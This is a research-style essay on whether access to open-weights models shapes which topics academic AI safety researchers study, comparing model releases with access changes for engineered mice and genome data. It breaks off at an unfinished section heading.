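# Open-weights model releases as natural experiments in how academic safety researchers choose their topics

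## The two explanations and the model releases that could test them

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn input text into output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model only through a website or programming interface, which makes it a closed model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which then has open weights. The companies that train the most capable models (labs) employ many of the people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep such models from causing harm. University and independent researchers (outsiders) also work on it, mostly without access to the internals of the labs' best models.

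Outsiders nonetheless often study the same topics as the labs. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted 66 safety papers under four headings: alignment (making a model act as its users want), evaluation (measuring what it can do and how safely it behaves), interpretability (explaining its inner workings) and robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). They collected lab papers and then papers citing those, which guarantees some overlap, so the sample can't show how similar the two groups' topics really are. The two groups worked under unequal conditions. Among the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied a model from the researchers' own organisation, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used a freely downloadable model.

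According to the productivity explanation, people in such different positions choose the same topics because they follow the same evidence about which topics yield results. Sparse autoencoders show how this could work. They are small networks trained to break a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into many features, few of them active at once. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released a large set of these tools and remarked that it had lowered the priority of basic research on them. The team works inside the company that trains the models, so lack of access is an unlikely reason. More likely, the team based the decision on where it expected progress to come from. A university group that read the same results and also moved on would end up with the lab's priorities without being forced to adopt them.

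According to the access explanation, outside researchers choose topics based on the models and tools they can get. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, and seven of them, all based mainly at universities, described access as a deciding factor in which projects went ahead. One wanted to study how a model's behaviour changes in response to fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. The project required a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model, and the largest downloadable models were too costly and complicated to fine-tune. Researchers in this position settle for projects they can do. If the labs sell an interface that suits tests of a model's answers, and publish tools for one kind of interpretability, outsiders will concentrate on those topics whether or not they would have chosen them freely. Interviews with 12 people establish that limits on access stop particular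 projects, but not how much those limits change the way a whole field divides its effort among topics.

Both explanations can be partly true. Both also predict shared topics, so counting shared topics cannot distinguish between them, but a sudden change in access to models might.

### Levels of access

Publishing weights is one level on a scale of access to models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven arrangements, from models that only the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. Five levels of access matter most for which topics safety researchers choose.

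**Chat or programming interface.** A researcher who can only send text and read the reply can still test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and whether it keeps refusing when the request is in Swahili or Morse code. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that plenty of such work remained, though one doctoral student complained about the cost of running enough trials for statistical significance. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that results can also become outdated, because a company can change the system behind a model's name. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between versions three months apart in 2023. Hidden instructions and filters also make it impossible for an outsider to tell whether a refusal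 comes from the model itself. They think a closed model is good enough to prove that a harmful behaviour can occur, but generally too unstable and opaque for researchers to explain it.

Some companies offer **hosted fine-tuning**, which lets customers send in training examples and then query the altered model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Researchers can use it to test how easily further training weakens a model's refusals. The company decides which training methods to offer and how much to disclose about them, which limits what researchers can conclude. Demand for this level of access is large. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample fine-tuned a model in some way.

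Open weights let researchers do white-box work, which uses a model's weights, activations or gradients as well as its outputs. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would alter a chosen measure of the output. With this access, researchers can study which internal parts produce a false statement and what happens when they alter those parts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the model is given the words "The truth is the", forcing three of its neurons to a high value produces the opposite meaning, such as "lie" in place of "truth". An interface that returns only text doesn't allow this. None of the 25 interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on a programming interface alone. A downloaded copy also stays fixed, so other people can repeat the experiment later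 on the same model.

**Open weights with training data and checkpoints.** Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Together with the data, they let researchers investigate where a behaviour came from. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that without them, when a model trained on human feedback does something worrying, researchers cannot tell whether it picked this up from the data or generalised to it unprompted. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built a set of models, *Pythia*, to study such questions. They found, for instance, that a passage's place in the training order does not affect the chance that the model memorises it.

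**Ready-made research tools** save labour and computing, since a group that downloads sparse autoencoders need not train its own. They don't permit any research that open weights don't already permit. Google's *Gemma Scope* page suggests using them to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A small group can use them to study which features become active when a jailbreak succeeds.

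Companies can also privately give chosen evaluators deeper access to a closed model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of such access, one of which includes a detailed breakdown of the training data. Private access does little for the many researchers who do not receive it.

People often call every downloadable model "open source", which blurs the difference between weights released alone and weights released with their training data. Most developers who publish weights withhold the data and the training code. Open-source software also normally has a licence that places few demands on its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the licences for Meta's Llama models restrict use, and that Meta supplies code for running the models but none for training them. Pythia's developers, by contrast, published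 data, training code and checkpoints under a standard open-source licence. The difference matters for the choice of topic because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges, nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. Researchers can study the finished model with either release, but Pythia also lets them study how training produced it.

Open weights are of little use to researchers without the hardware to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form, which would cost $200,000 or more before servers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test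 of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers are the reason, and they built a shared service that lets researchers experiment with large models remotely. Some researchers may have chosen small models because they suited the question, so the 60.6% figure is only a rough guide to how many cannot afford to use larger ones.

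### Eight releases

The table lists releases that changed what outsiders could do, beginning with GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI published the smallest version in February 2019 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. It published the largest about nine months later, partly, it said, to help others detect the model's output. The next large step was Meta's release of LLaMA. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta wrote that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how and why large models work. Later entries also include tools, such as those Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models.

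| Date | Release | Released by | What came out | What outsiders could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Weights in stages, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with code | Build detectors for the model's text; test how fine-tuning could turn it to propaganda |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Four sizes, 7 to 65 billion parameters, for approved applicants and non-commercial use | Inspect and fine-tune a model that was strong for its size |
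| April 2023 | Pythia | Biderman and colleagues, led from the research group EleutherAI | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with data, code and 154 checkpoints each | Trace when a behaviour appears in training and which data came before it |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Base and chat versions, under a licence that allowed most commercial use | Examine a chat model's safety training from the inside, and try to undo it |
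| 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models | Search for internal features without first training the tools |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | Weights of a model that writes out reasoning before it answers, plus smaller versions | Study and alter the process that produces the reasoning text |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Its first open weights since 2019 | Inspect and fine-tune a recent OpenAI model |
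| 19 December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Sparse autoencoders and related tools for every Gemma 3 size, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Follow more complex behaviour, including that of chat versions, through all layers |

None of the 2023 releases gave outsiders their first downloadable models. Before LLaMA, they could already download GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM, all of which Biderman and colleagues compare with Pythia. The releases often improved the quality of the models available, which can determine whether researchers can study a topic at all. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models handle variable binding, in which a user tells the model that x stands for one thing and y for another and then continues the conversation in those terms. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large downloadable models of the time struggled, and the researcher wondered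 whether it was worth looking for the mechanism of a skill that the model barely had.

That gap has since narrowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag of advanced open models behind closed ones at only several months. Size has become the larger obstacle. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 overview from the industry analyst RedMonk, says people are very unlikely to run it on their own machines. Developers still release small models too. Solaiman and colleagues note that a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

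### Why a release resembles an experiment

In a natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control changes conditions for some people or topics but not others, so the investigator can compare the two groups afterwards. In an ordinary experiment, the investigator decides who receives a treatment, usually at random.

A release has several of these features. The developer picks the date, usually for reasons that have little to do with outsiders' research plans. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the largest version of GPT-2, it considered evidence of misuse and how convincing people found the text. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. A doctoral student in interpretability had no part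 in that decision, but could do more research once the model was released.

Releases also affect people and topics unequally. Meta's own staff could already work with LLaMA's weights before the announcement on 24 February 2023, whereas approved university applicants gained access to the model's internals. The release gave white-box research a better model to study, while research that needs only a model's replies could continue through the interfaces that companies already sold. An observer can therefore compare outsiders with lab staff, or white-box topics with topics that need only replies, before and after that date.

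If the access explanation is right, outsiders' work should shift soon after a release, mostly in the topics that the release made it possible to study. If the productivity explanation is right, agendas should stay roughly where they were until new results arrive, because a release alone doesn't show that a topic is worth studying. A shift could bring outsiders closer to the labs' topics or take them further away, since new access makes both possible.

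The eight releases also differ in which constraint they loosened. LLaMA gave outside researchers a better model, and Pythia added a record of training that LLaMA lacked. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope tools in July 2024, when the weights of the Gemma 2 models were already open. A change in topics after that release would therefore suggest that the difficulty of building tools, rather than a lack of access to the models, had limited what researchers studied.

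## What convergence or divergence after a release would show

The simplest way to use a release as a test is to check whether the way outsiders divide their effort among topics becomes more like the labs' (convergence) or less like it (divergence). On the simple reading, convergence favours the productivity explanation, because outsiders had more to choose from and still chose what the labs study. Divergence favours the access explanation, because outsiders left the shared topics once they had an alternative.

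Convergence after a release is not evidence for the productivity explanation if outsiders differed from the labs beforehand because they lacked weights. Suppose a university group wants to do interpretability, as the labs already do, but can't get the weights of a good enough model, so it tests refusals through an API instead. When a company publishes suitable weights, the group switches to interpretability and its agenda moves towards the labs'. The group's agenda had differed because it lacked access, and it changed because the release provided that access. Under the simple test, however, the switch would count as evidence for productivity.

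### Four possible outcomes

What a change means therefore depends on how similar the two agendas were to begin with.

| Agendas before | Agendas after | What the outcome supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Productivity, weakly: outsiders could have left the labs' topics and stayed | The release left the real obstacle in place, such as the cost of hardware |
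| Similar | Dissimilar | Access: outsiders had shared the labs' topics for want of alternatives | The labs changed their own topics, or stopped publishing on some of them |
| Dissimilar | Similar | Access as the cause of the earlier gap; possibly productivity as the reason outsiders then chose the labs' topics | Outsiders copied the labs, or used tools that the labs supplied |
| Dissimilar | Dissimilar | Neither explanation in its simple form | Outsiders have different aims or skills, or the released model was too weak to matter |

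The productivity explanation is hardest to reconcile with agendas that start similar and then diverge. If outsiders follow the same evidence as the labs, access to a new model shouldn't lead them to different topics. Agendas that start apart and then converge fit both explanations, and this is probably the more common case. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. These are correlations, and they concern machine learning in general, but they suggest that academics were already moving away from the most compute-intensive topics before the releases of 2023. If safety research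 followed the same pattern, academic and lab agendas already differed before those releases, and convergence afterwards would be weak evidence for the productivity explanation.

Agendas can also remain different for reasons unrelated to access. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that companies value small improvements on well-explored problems, which offer academics little that is new. Two groups can read the same results and choose different topics because one would benefit more than the other from working on the same topic. The productivity explanation predicts shared topics only where both groups would benefit similarly.

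### Measuring the overlap

A test needs a number for how similar two agendas are. One measure takes the smaller of the two groups' shares for each topic and adds up the results:

overlap = sum over all topics of min(labs' share, outsiders' share)

The overlap between the groups' topics is 0% if they have no topic in common and 100% if they divide their effort identically. The figures below are invented and rest on the simplifying assumption that only interpretability research needs model weights. "Human feedback" means training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

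| Topic (invented shares, %) | Labs | Outsiders before | Outsiders after | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Robustness | 15 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 80 |

Overlap rises from 65% to 80%, and interpretability accounts for the whole rise. Outsiders still do half as much work on human feedback as the labs, although nothing prevented them from doing more. In robustness they moved further from the labs, but this doesn't affect the overlap figure, which counts only the smaller of the two groups' shares in each topic. The breakdown by topic therefore points to access, even though the total alone looks like evidence for productivity.

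The same access effect could also have lowered the overlap. If outsiders had rushed into interpretability and ended at 5% human feedback, 60% interpretability, 10% robustness and 25% other, the overlap would have fallen to 60%. The cause would be the same, but more people would have responded to it, and we would draw the opposite conclusion from the simple test.

The result also depends on how finely an analyst divides the topics. If interpretability and robustness were a single category, the overlap in the example would rise from 70% to 80%, a gain of 10 points instead of 15. The boundary of safety research itself is just as uncertain. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compared the results with another team's classification of some of the same papers. Of the 1,882 papers that the other team called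 safety research, Silva's first screening put only 27.3% under safety. Most of the rest went under reliability or general machine learning, because Silva used a narrower definition centred on highly capable systems. An analyst who changed definitions between the counts before and after a release could make a convergence appear or disappear.

### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence in an explanation. In its odds form:

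odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under productivity ÷ probability of the result under access)

Suppose someone initially thinks the productivity and access explanations are equally likely. They expect convergence to follow a release 70% of the time if the productivity explanation is right and 50% of the time if the access explanation is right. Seeing convergence would multiply the odds of the productivity explanation by 70/50, or 1.4, raising its probability from 50% to about 58%. Seeing anything else would lower it to 37.5%.

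The 50% figure is the most open to dispute. If outsiders began far from the labs because they lacked weights, convergence might be 80% likely under the access explanation. Observing it would then lower the probability of the productivity explanation to about 47%. An analyst who doesn't know how far from the labs outsiders began can't tell whether convergence should raise or lower that probability.

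More releases add less evidence than they would if they were independent. If all eight releases listed earlier led to convergence, and each counted as independent evidence at 1.4 to 1, the probability of productivity would reach about 94%. But LLaMA and Pythia came out within about two months of each other, and many of the same people used both.

A more specific prediction can better separate the two explanations. Suppose outsiders shifted towards topics that need weights and not towards others, while lab staff showed no such shift. Someone might judge this pattern 60% likely if the access explanation is true and 15% likely if the productivity explanation is true. Starting from even odds, observing the pattern would raise the probability of the access explanation to 80%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why the design of the comparison matters more than the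 number of releases.

### A better comparison

Counting papers about a model before and after its release can show that researchers took up the model, but not that the release changed their choice of topics. Besiroglu and colleagues counted papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that studied BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Those researchers might have studied the same topics with another model if Google had not released BERT.

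Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by adding a comparison group. For work that needs weights, the calculation is:

effect = (outsiders after − outsiders before) − (lab staff after − lab staff before)

Lab staff are a suitable comparison group because a release changes less for them. The method assumes parallel trends, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) define in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* as the condition that, without the event, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups may start at different levels. Baker and colleagues also assume that nobody responds before the event. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, so a researcher could have planned a project around the largest version before it came out. In that case, Baker and colleagues would date the event from the announcement.

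Parallel trends is a strong assumption here because outsiders and lab staff differ in many ways besides access. Adding a second comparison between topics that need weights and topics that don't makes the assumption easier to defend. The figures below are again invented.

| Papers per 100 researchers a year (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, topics that need weights | 10 | 25 | +15 |
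| Outsiders, topics that do not | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Lab staff, topics that need weights | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Lab staff, topics that do not | 30 | 34 | +4 |

Ordinary difference-in-differences on the topics that need weights gives 15 − 6 = 9 extra papers. A triple difference, the fuller calculation, gives (15 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 8. It subtracts the effects of anything that made outsiders more productive in every topic, such as a rise in their funding, and anything that made work with weights more attractive to everyone, such as a new technique. It assumes that, without the release, the gap between the two kinds of topic would have changed by the same amount among outsiders as among lab staff. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) calls this weaker condition "parallel trend-in-trends".

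De Nicolò and colleagues also show how the method goes wrong when the event affects the comparison group. They studied an Italian tax scheme that raised employment by about 6.8% in the industries it targeted and by 3.8% in other local industries. A standard triple difference understated the benefit because the comparison industries had gained too. With a model release, the method probably overstates the effect, because outsiders have limited time and a doctoral student who takes up interpretability may drop a project on refusals. In the example, outsiders' output on topics that don't need weights rose by 5 papers. If it would have risen by 8 without the release, the true effect is 5 papers and the estimate of 8 is too high. An analyst can check for this by following individual researchers to see what they gave up.

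Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so parallel trends can't be tested directly. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that recent work cautions against relying on such tests. One reason is that a small sample can hide a real difference. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes an alternative that allows for a steady difference in trend between the groups. It ranks the change after the event among the changes in earlier periods. If the periods were otherwise alike, the change after a release would be larger than all of 19 earlier ones by chance about one time in 20. For LLaMA, 19 quarters of earlier data would reach back to 2018, before GPT-2, when hardly anyone was doing this kind of research.

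Shares of papers are also hard to interpret because they must add up to 100%. When one topic's share rises, the combined share of the others falls, even if nobody abandons them. In the first invented example, outsiders' "other" work fell from 50% to 30% of their papers, but if they wrote 100 papers before the release and 200 after, it grew from 50 papers to 60. Ordinary difference-in-differences can predict impossible shares. If the labs cut a topic from 30% to 15% and outsiders began at 10%, it predicts that outsiders would have ended at −5% without the release.

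*Compositional Difference-in-Differences* (Boussim, 2025) avoids this by assuming parallel changes in the ratios between topics. The analyst multiplies each of the outsiders' earlier shares by the factor by which the labs' share of that topic changed, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose that over the same period the labs' interpretability share had risen from 20% to 25%, their "other" share had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the rest had not changed. The outsiders' earlier interpretability share of 10% becomes 12.5% before rescaling and 13.5% after. Their actual share after the release was 25%, so the estimated effect of the release would be 11.5 points rather than the full 15.

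In *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) warn that pooling everyone still waiting for a release into one comparison group can bias a triple difference. This matters here because the eight releases came out over almost seven years, so analysts may compare people who have already benefited from one release with people still waiting for another. The paper also shows that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally invalid when the analyst has to adjust for background characteristics. Hardware is an obvious characteristic to adjust for, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that, in 2021 NeurIPS papers, groups with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as groups without them.

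The main practical obstacle is the small number of early papers. Papers can be sorted roughly by their need for weights, because Silva's classification recorded whether each one analysed a model's internals, as 37.6% of the safety papers did. But the ten conferences accepted only 160 safety papers, on Silva's narrow definition, from 2020 through 2022. Divided among the four rows of a triple difference, that is about 13 papers per row per year before LLaMA. Individual topics can have even fewer papers. Silva found 14 on scheming and deception in all six years, so a release could double the work on that topic without any of these methods detecting it.

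### Other causes of a change in topics

Even in a well-designed comparison, an apparent effect of a release can have another cause. One reason is that developers choose which models to release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined 86 models and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights if it scored 10 points above the best open model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Outsiders therefore seldom receive a model far better than those they already have, and past releases are weak evidence of what a frontier release would do. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Chinese labs are more likely than American ones to release models openly, so a comparison of open and closed releases is partly a comparison of countries.

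A developer's motives are a more direct problem, because a company could release a model to encourage work on topics it cares about, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out. They mention OPT, an open model from 2022, whose developers hoped that outside researchers would help with robustness, bias and toxicity. If a company publishes weights because interest in a topic is already growing, the growth will look like a result of the release. An analyst could compare what happens after an open release with what happens after the release of a closed model of similar quality and date, which brings the same excitement without the weights.

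The releases of early 2023 also coincided with unusually large changes in the field. OpenAI launched ChatGPT three months before LLaMA came out, and GPT-4 followed LLaMA by 18 days. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking and restraining models grew, which Silva connects with the arrival of chat models. The number of papers on interpretability and related topics still rose over that period, from about 19 to more than 400, so the falling share does not show that open weights did nothing for interpretability.

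Habibi tried to separate LLaMA's effect from GPT-4's by ending the study period just before GPT-4 came out, and the estimated rise in researchers' coding activity shrank but remained. That works for code, which researchers post daily, but papers take months, so a window of two or three weeks would contain almost none of the work that LLaMA prompted. ChatGPT's effect is even harder to exclude because it kept growing. A triple difference removes the part that affected outsiders and lab staff equally. But ChatGPT also gave outsiders a new system they could test by chatting with it, which would have drawn some of them towards topics that don't need weights and so hidden part of LLaMA's effect.

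Changes in funding and training can shift researchers' topics at the same time as a release. Silva describes safety researchers as a community with overlapping funding networks, so one funder's decision may reach many groups at once. If a foundation invites proposals on interpretability in the month after a release, or a fellowship programme starts placing its students with interpretability mentors, outsiders' agendas will change regardless of which models they can download. Analysts could record the dates of such calls and compare researchers who received the money with those who didn't. They shouldn't simply exclude the funded researchers, though, because the release may have prompted the call by making the work possible, and the grants would then be part of the release's effect.

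Outsiders may also copy the labs. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), generative AI research from five companies received 119,845 citations between 2020 and March 2025, compared with 78,858 for research from six leading American universities. A student who picks a topic because a famous lab published on it adds to the overlap without judging whether the topic is productive. To distinguish copying from judgement, an analyst needs a case where the evidence changes but access does not. If a well-known lab result fails to replicate, researchers who follow the evidence should leave the topic, while those who copy the lab should stay until the lab leaves.

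The two groups also exchange members. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that academics constantly move to company labs and back, and those who return to a university may bring a lab's agenda with them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers in general, estimates that the odds of using an open-weight model are 2.23 times as high for researchers at Chinese institutions. If more researchers from such institutions enter safety research after a release, outsiders' average agenda could shift even if no individual changes topic. The best remedy is to follow the same people over time and classify them by where they worked before the release. Where that is impossible, the method in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) allows a group's make-up to change and compares people with similar characteristics.

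Comparisons with the labs rely on what they publish, which may differ from what they study. Companies publish to attract staff and impress investors, as Besiroglu and colleagues note, and withhold results that would help competitors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Suppose the labs in the first invented example stopped publishing half their work on human feedback. That topic would fall from 40% to 25% of their visible papers, and the overlap with outsiders' original agenda would rise from 65% to about 74% without anyone changing what they studied. Analysts can guard against this by holding each topic's share of the labs' papers at its level before the release. They can also use other evidence of what the labs work on, such as job advertisements and published research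 plans.

The released model may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers want to study, such as variable binding. Outside researchers may then keep their old topics because the release didn't give them the access they needed, and an analyst could mistake this for evidence that lack of access never held them back. Before counting papers, the analyst can reduce this risk by testing which behaviours the model reliably shows. If lack of access did hold researchers back, their work should shift only toward topics that depend on those behaviours, and should shift more when a later release shows more of them.

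## How wider access changed research topics in other sciences

Economists have measured how researchers in other sciences responded when a costly or restricted tool suddenly became easy to get. Three usable comparisons are genetically engineered mice, the human genome sequence, and a motion sensor made for a games console. Research with the tool increased in all three cases. For the mice and the sensor, economists also tracked research topics, which became more varied. In both cases, newcomers responded more strongly than established users.

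### Engineered mice

Biologists study human diseases in mice with particular genetic changes. In the 1990s a new strain took at least 18 months to make, so borrowing one from another scientist saved a great deal of work. DuPont, a chemicals company, controlled the patents on two ways of making such mice: Cre-lox, which turns off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco, which inserts a gene that makes the mouse prone to cancer. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) report in *Of Mice and Academics* that two scientists could share one of these mice only if they signed a licence, paid a fee, reported their progress to DuPont every year and gave the company rights over any resulting commercial product.

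The US National Institutes of Health negotiated looser terms for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice in July 1999. Academics could then get the mice under a simple licence, many of them from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit breeder. Scientists had lobbied for such a change for years, but they didn't know when it would come or how far it would go. Knock-out mice, a third engineered kind, make a good comparison group. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on the technique, so these mice were available throughout.

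In a later draft of the same paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) collected 2,171 articles that each introduced one mouse. Of these, 28 introduced Cre-lox mice and 102 introduced Onco mice. The rest described knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations, which the agreements didn't affect. Researchers who use a mouse usually cite the article that introduced it, so citations show who took it up and for what. The economists applied difference-in-differences to citations up to 2006, allowing for each article's age and usual citation rate, and estimated that citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30%. After a two-year adjustment period, the rise was 22% for the first three years and 43% after that.

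They also separated citations that brought something new to a mouse from those that didn't.

| Feature of the citing paper | Change where the feature was new to that mouse | Change where it was not new |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not statistically significant) |
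| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The average article in the sample received citations from 11.7 new senior authors and 3.9 returning ones a year. As a rough calculation, applying the estimates to those averages implies that new authors supplied about nine in ten of the extra citations, although they already made up three quarters of the total. By the same calculation, the share of keywords that were new to the mouse rose from about 57% to 65%. That is a noticeable shift in topics, but most of the keywords would have been new anyway.

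"New" here means that an author or keyword is new to one mouse. A cancer researcher who had spent ten years on the same kind of tumour and switched to an Onco mouse in 2000 would count as a new author, and might bring new keywords, without having changed topic. The figures therefore measure how varied the uses of a tool became rather than how varied a field became. Counts of the topics of papers that cite LLaMA would have the same problem.

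The evidence for greater variety also weakens under a stricter test. In the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports estimates that let the opened mice follow their own trend before the agreements and a different one afterwards. The initial rise in new keywords shrinks to 13% and is no longer statistically significant. New keywords then grow about 5% a year faster than before, and old keywords 4.5% a year faster, though the estimate for old keywords is not significant. The opened mice had no distinct trend before the agreements, which supports the finding that access increased research, but the finding that access favoured new topics over old ones is less secure.

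The two agreements increased different kinds of research. Before 1998, scientists could hardly get Cre-lox mice. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal threat to anyone who wanted to develop a product. Murray and colleagues estimate that citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 120% in basic-research journals, with no change in applied journals. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic ones. The size of the Cre-lox increase is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 28 mice, but the contrast fits the access explanation well, since the research that grew was the kind the old restrictions had blocked.

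### Why access might spread academics out

The economists had predicted greater variety from a model of how universities differ from companies. An academic may choose what to do with an idea, while a company can tell its researchers to take the most practical next step. Suppose an academic wants to take that step with probability α, that it succeeds with probability p, that success is worth Π, and that the researcher costs w. The expected value of that stage of research is then

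value without openness = αpΠ − w

If the academic would rather do something else, the line of research stalls. Openness lets people working on other lines find out about it, and one of them takes the step with probability φ:

value with openness = [α + (1 − α)φ]pΠ − w

With invented values of α = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the chance that somebody attempts the step rises from 60% to 80%. Murray and colleagues point out in the 2008 draft that a company gains nothing this way, because it can already order its researchers to take the step.

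If the model applies to AI safety, a release should lead academics to change topics but leave the labs' agendas roughly the same. Whether this made the two groups' research more similar would depend on how different it was before the release.

A standard argument for patents is that people invest less in making a tool if others can use it freely. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report in the published version of their paper that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. AI developers face commercial rivals and much larger costs, so this finding is weak evidence that they would keep releasing models.

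### Genes under temporary restriction

A study of the human genome gives stronger evidence that access can shift researchers' attention between equally promising subjects. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released each gene's sequence as soon as it was ready. Celera, a private company, published its own draft of the genome in 2001, and for up to two years it restricted the use of its data on genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Everyone knew the public project would reach the remaining genes by 2003.

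Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with the other genes in a set of 27,882. By 2009, Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms don't account for the whole gap, because the public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical value and left Celera with less promising ones. The number of earlier papers about each gene confirmed this. After adjusting for those papers, Williams estimated the loss in later research and products at about 20% to 30%.

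She then compared Celera genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes it sequenced first. The two groups seemed about equally promising but differed in how long the restriction lasted. Publications rose for the first group in 2002 and for the second in 2003. For years, scientists had also linked a larger proportion of the first group to a trait or disease. The results were consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never making it up.

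If the productivity explanation were sufficient, researchers would have studied both groups equally. Some evidently waited or worked on something else, even though academics could use the data for their own research throughout. However, the difference in publications in 2002 was significant only at the 10% level, although the later differences in known links were statistically stronger in some years. A disadvantage that lasts a year is also weak evidence of how researchers respond to a permanent one, as with a closed model.

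Williams measured the amount of research on each gene, but not whether researchers' topics became more varied. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably studied freely available ones instead, so part of the 20% to 30% reduction was probably research that moved rather than research that was lost. That would make the figure less useful as a measure of harm to science, but it would still be evidence about topic choice, because moving to another gene is a change of topic.

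### A motion sensor from a games console

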